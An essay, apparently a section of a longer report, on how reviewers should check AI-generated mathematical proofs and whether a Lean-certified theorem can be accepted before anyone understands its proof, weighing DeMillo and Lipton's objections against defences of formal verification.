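Nobody seems to have measured how many reviewers a critical lemma needs, but simple arithmetic can help decide whether two reviewers should check the same lemmas or divide the proof between them. Suppose a proof has ten lemmas, exactly one is wrong, and each reviewer has time to check five. A reviewer who checks that lemma misses the error with probability *m*. If the reviewers divide the proof, they find the error with probability 1 − *m*. If they independently check the same five lemmas, they find it with probability *q*(1 − *m*²), where *q* is the probability that the error is among those five. Checking the same five is better only if *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *m*).

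*q* has to be above 83% if reviewers miss one error in five, and above 67% if they miss half. It is therefore usually better for reviewers to read every lemma once before reading any twice, unless they are very sure which lemmas are likely to contain errors. Any further time should go to a second reading of the lemmas that the rest of the proof depends on most, since even careful judges overlook errors, as those of the Open Proof Corpus did.

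A public record should name each theorem and say what kind of check it has had. OpenAI's August release did this well in its metadata, which listed 12 main results, with the name, file and axioms of each in Lean, and gave the review status as "agent-reviewed" (noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company's blog). A reader could see that no human reviewer had yet signed off, and could compare 12 statements instead of searching 249 pages. By contrast, *OpenAI Math Collection* puts a single Lean badge on a whole family of papers, so a reader can't tell from the badge which theorem Lean has checked.

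Epoch AI, a research organisation, records approval by programs separately from approval by mathematicians in its collection of open problems. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), a problem's page records when a program accepts a model's solution, but the headline count rises only after a mathematician confirms the solution. No study appears to show that such records prevent mistakes, but they take little effort to keep, and the people who did the checking already have the information.

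Each approval should also apply to one specific version of the file. OpenAI revised more than a dozen manuscripts within two days of releasing them, and a referee's approval of an earlier version would not have covered the revised one. To address this, Palomar registers a fixed snapshot, and AGMAI asks for a record of changes. If a revision alters a lemma, reviewers need to recheck that lemma and whatever uses it.

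When a result turns out to be wrong, as happened in OpenAI's October release, reviewers can use a map like the one in FormalTCS to quickly trace everything that depends on it. Marking the dependent theorems as unsupported seems better than deleting them, because some may have another proof.

The record has to include assumptions that nobody formalised, or this tracing will miss them. For example, both Lean proofs of the unit distance theorem assume a result by Shafarevich. If someone found a fault in that result, Lean would still accept both proofs, but neither would establish the theorem, and only a reader who had seen the list of assumptions would know.

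## Whether a theorem can be accepted before anyone understands its proof

A review record may show that a proof has passed every check even if nobody understands it. According to slides by Macbeth (2025), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described a nightmare at a 2023 workshop in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million incomprehensible lines of code. The proof that arrived three years later had 17 million lines, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it before anyone had written out the argument for human readers.

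Whether it is a problem to accept a theorem before anyone understands its proof depends on what the proof is for. A proof can provide *warrant*, or good reason to believe the theorem. It can also explain why the theorem holds, and it can supply methods that other people reuse. Even a simple proof can do some of these better than others. For example, one can prove by induction that the first *n* odd numbers add up to n², since 1 = 1² and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². This proof removes all doubt, but many people learn more from a picture in which each odd number of dots forms an L-shaped border that enlarges a square. Induction can also be reused to prove many theorems that have nothing to do with squares.

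Some accepted proofs give us reason to believe a theorem but little else. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, mention a computer search showing that a Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution. The program found no such puzzle with 16 clues, but we learn nothing from that about why the minimum is 17.

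One can also have strong reason to believe a mathematical statement without a proof. In the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, a number that is not prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so it has less than one chance in 10³⁰ of passing 50 rounds. Referees make mistakes far more often than that. Yet mathematicians don't count 50 passes as a proof that the number is prime, so reliability alone evidently doesn't make something a proof.

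Accepting a theorem here means using it as a premise in later derivations. A statement is a theorem if it has a valid derivation, whether or not anyone understands that derivation. The dispute is over whether a check that nobody can follow is enough evidence that a valid derivation exists, and whether mathematicians should be satisfied with that.

### The case for requiring understanding

The best-known argument comes from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They were criticising computer scientists who hoped to prove programs correct with long formal derivations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

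1. A proof on its own gives only limited confidence in its theorem.
2. Confidence grows as other mathematicians read the proof, put it in their own words, generalise it, use the theorem and connect it with other subjects.
3. A proof can go through this process only if people can read it.
4. Nobody can really read a long formal verification.
5. So people must believe it blindly or not at all.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese group who announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group obtained the American result.

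The argument is weakest at its conclusion, which follows only if the social process is the only source of confidence. That was easier to believe in 1979, when De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never report success on a real program. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan point out in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009) that people had by then verified optimising compilers and parts of operating systems. Some of the social process also works without a readable proof, since mathematicians can use a theorem as a lemma and gain confidence in it when no contradiction appears.

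In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede give a different reason for requiring understanding. They argue that proof is distinctive because it offers reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians trust one another in practice, but any of them could in principle check a proof alone. People therefore have to be able to understand a proof's ideas and pass them on. De Toffoli and Duede admit that many such proofs have gaps and small mistakes.

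Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable as a source of knowledge. On their view, a formal error matters because it is a sign that the reasoning differs from successful mathematical reasoning. Even if they are right about what makes a proof valuable, a formal check could still be an excellent reason to believe the theorem.

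The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He follows Descartes in accepting nothing until he has convinced himself of it, so he does not think he *knows* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to refute this by picturing a third point will end up convinced that it is true, but reading that Lean has accepted it doesn't have this effect.

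### Specification, regress and utility

In November 2026, DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three people who wrote the 1979 paper, applied its argument to OpenAI's October release. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they raise three objections, which they call specification, regress and utility.

The specification objection is that a valid proof can fail to establish the intended claim if its definitions are wrong. By Euler's formula, a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities. The formula fails for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, giving 4. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples and argument to find a definition that excluded such cases.

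This objection is sound, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why no program can remove it entirely. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if it has a formal version of the question, and somebody has to check that version too. The regress ends only when a person judges what a formal statement means, which requires understanding the statement but not the proof. Lean might even have helped Euler, because the formula has no valid proof under a definition that admits the hollow cube, so anyone trying to formalise it would have had to look for the missing condition.

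The regress objection is that somebody has to check the checker. DeMillo and Lipton say a mathematician must trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. The model's reasoning does not belong on that list. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that nobody needs to trust a model's proposed proof if the kernel rejects incorrect ones. The kernel and the software around it do need trust, as the bugs of summer 2026 showed.

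Some of their evidence is also weaker than it looks. They say the checker nanoda missed the false Collatz disproof because it shared blind spots with Lean's kernel, but the two programs had unrelated faults. They take OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts as a sign that its automated process is fragile, but those manuscripts came without Lean code. They are right about their most serious worry, that one false theorem in a shared library would make every statement provable. But running the library through several checkers is a good defence that doesn't require anyone to understand the proofs.

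DeMillo and Lipton's utility objection is that even if the definitions are perfect and the checker is flawless, a proof nobody can read carries only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". A proof is useful because other people can apply its techniques elsewhere.

An author can learn more from formalising a proof than whether it is correct. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different positive square numbers. A reviewer thought it very unlikely to be right and suggested formalising it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how doing so exposed a step that he had not proved. He had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of polynomials, but he needed to show that their values are never square numbers. The first claim does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not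 the square of a polynomial, but when *t* is 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Lean confirmed that the theorem would follow from the missing claim, so anyone continuing the work knows what remains to be proved.

### Unread proofs and repeatable checks

Defenders of machine proofs reply that mathematicians already rely on arguments they have not read. In the slides *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Riehl quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who believed that every study group on his theory of condensed mathematics had stopped short of one difficult proof. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than anyone can take in. According to Tanswell and Berg, even mathematicians who worked on it expect it to contain many errors but believe experts could fix them without substantial new mathematics.

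These examples show that individual mathematicians can accept a theorem without understanding its proof, but not that a theorem is acceptable when *nobody* understands any of its proof. Somebody wrote each part of the classification and could answer questions about it, and the belief that its errors are fixable depends on such people. When nobody understands any of a formal proof, support for it has to come from the check instead.

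That support is better than an appeal to authority if the check is repeatable. When an expert vouches for a theorem, a listener can only judge whether the expert is honest and competent. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a proof checker, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof. Neal McBurnett downloaded and checked the formal proofs in OpenAI's release, though he says in McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*, that he did not understand any of them. Someone who only reads that Lean accepted a proof is still relying on testimony, as Friedman says. But most readers of a journal rely on its referees in the same way.

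A person who reruns the check still has to trust the program. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the program used to prove the four-colour theorem from a deep learning model. The four-colour proof was too long for anyone to survey, but the program's rules were known and intelligible, and a mathematician could have followed them by hand on any one case. A deep learning model does not work by rules that people can inspect like this. By this standard, Lean's kernel resembles the four-colour program, even when a language model wrote the proof it checks.

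De Toffoli and Duede's test therefore gives a less clear result than they suggest. A person working alone could in principle follow a formal proof, since each step applies an explicit rule. Cutts estimates in *AI is turning math into a science* (2026) that just reading the original Riemann proof would take more than 13 working years. At that speed, the shortened version of about 76,000 lines would take 16 eight-hour days. But such a proof lacks intelligibility, and someone could check every line without seeing the idea behind it.

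The possibility of a bug is also not enough reason to reject a machine-checked theorem. De Toffoli (2021) argues in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* that a genuine proof can be too high a standard for justified belief, because careful mathematicians sometimes make mistakes. If a fallible human argument can justify belief in a theorem, a small chance of error in several checkers should not prevent a machine check from doing the same.

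### Explaining a theorem later

Another reply is that understanding can come after certification. Fukui calls the gap between them an "understanding debt". Work on understanding the Riemann proof began almost at once. By the end of November there was a 265-page guide, though it assumed 13 hypotheses, and three mathematicians had proposed an open collaboration to produce a readable proof. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for finding its "right proof".

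But there is no guarantee that anyone will succeed. The four-colour theorem got its first computer proof in 1976, and a simpler proof in 1997 still needed a computer. Asperti and colleagues argue that some theorems with simple statements may have no simple proofs. One reason to expect this is that, in any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no computable formula can give an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of its statement. If there were one, a program could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that limit, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

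Accepting a theorem before anyone understands its proof could also make a later explanation less likely, because people may lose interest once a problem counts as solved. DeMillo and Lipton cite Tao's warning that releasing machine solutions that nobody has digested may discourage mathematicians from exploring other approaches.

### Two ways to use a theorem

Accepting a certified theorem is easiest to justify when later work uses it only as a premise. Many papers in number theory prove results of the form "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". DeMillo and Lipton remark that nobody systematically goes through the literature deleting the "if" when a conjecture is settled. But deleting it does sometimes make a real difference.

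The Miller–Rabin test again provides an example. Each round of the test uses a number called a base, normally chosen at random. Gary Miller's original version from 1976 tries every base up to a fixed limit instead. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, every number *n* that is not prime fails for some base no larger than 2(ln n)², a limit that Eric Bach later established. For a 100-digit number, this means trying at most about 106,000 bases. While the hypothesis was unproved, passing all of them was only evidence that the number was prime. Now it is a proof. (Other methods could already prove this without the hypothesis.)

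To use the result, a mathematician has to know exactly what Lean certified. Miller's test needs the hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved that version. Knowing why the hypothesis is true would add nothing to the argument about primes, but it could matter if a later derivation needed a slightly stronger theorem, because someone who understood the proof might see how to strengthen the result.

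The case for requiring understanding is much stronger when a proof is valuable mainly for its method. In the 1960s Paul Cohen showed that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, does not follow from the standard axioms of set theory. He used a new technique called forcing, which De Millo and colleagues describe as so radical that hardly anyone understood the proof at first. Others connected it with familiar ideas and generalised it, and by 1979 it was routine material for graduate students in set theory. If a machine had certified Cohen's theorem without a readable proof, set theorists would have known the result but would not have learned forcing, which they later used to answer many other questions.

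Fukui's claim that methods spread only through minds seems too strong. In the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, reading earlier machine proofs helped o3 prove the target theorem, apparently because it picked up methods from them. Models may be able to pass methods to one another even when no person understands them, but that will not satisfy anyone who wants mathematicians to have those methods.

### What each position asks of a reviewer

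If acceptance requires understanding, reviewers have to be able to explain the argument as well as check it. As a public test, DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to choose one theorem and send somebody to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions. They suggest these meetings because the society accepts all reasonable abstracts for talks.

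This test would be a good way to find out whether anyone understands a result, and it might expose a misread problem, but it is a poor test of validity. Nick Katz heard Wiles lecture on his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and missed the flaw in it. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding his proof, so he might have failed the test even if the proof was valid.

If a machine check is enough to accept a theorem, reviewers can concentrate on the formal statement and the axioms, and leave the explanation to other people or a later date. Fukui points out that journals ask referees to judge five things together: whether the proof is correct, whether it proves what it claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and indirectly who deserves credit. A proof checker deals with correctness and helps people compare the theorem with the claim,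 but people still have to judge the other three.

The two positions require nearly the same work when a proof exists only in ordinary language. Without a formal check, people have to follow the steps to establish that the theorem is true, so even someone who cares only about truth needs a reviewer who understands the argument. This applies to every manuscript in OpenAI's release that had no machine check of its main result.

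If a critic would still object to a theorem that was certainly true, the disagreement is about values rather than facts. The specification and regress objections would disappear, since they concern the risk of error, which better evidence about definitions and checkers can reduce. The utility objection would remain. Cutts reports that a year before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said of a hypothetical huge Lean proof of the hypothesis, "I just don't care that that exists", without suggesting that Lean might be wrong.

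Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind takes nearly the opposite view. In a remark quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he argues that mathematicians who see value in discovering truths, whether or not we can understand them, should welcome AI's ability to find and confirm them. In *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), Avigad holds that mathematics aims at understanding as well as true statements. One can agree with Avigad and still accept a theorem before understanding it.

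The disagreement is partly about the word "proof". DeMillo and Lipton say that unreadable machine output does not function as a proof, but they would not outlaw Lean proofs any more than they would outlaw long, boring calculations. A mathematician who uses the word their way can still believe a certified theorem and build on it. The difference in values matters more than the definition when experts decide how to spend their time. Someone who mainly wants more true theorems will prefer to check the statement of the next candidate, while someone who mainly wants understanding will prefer to explain a theorem that Lean has already certified.
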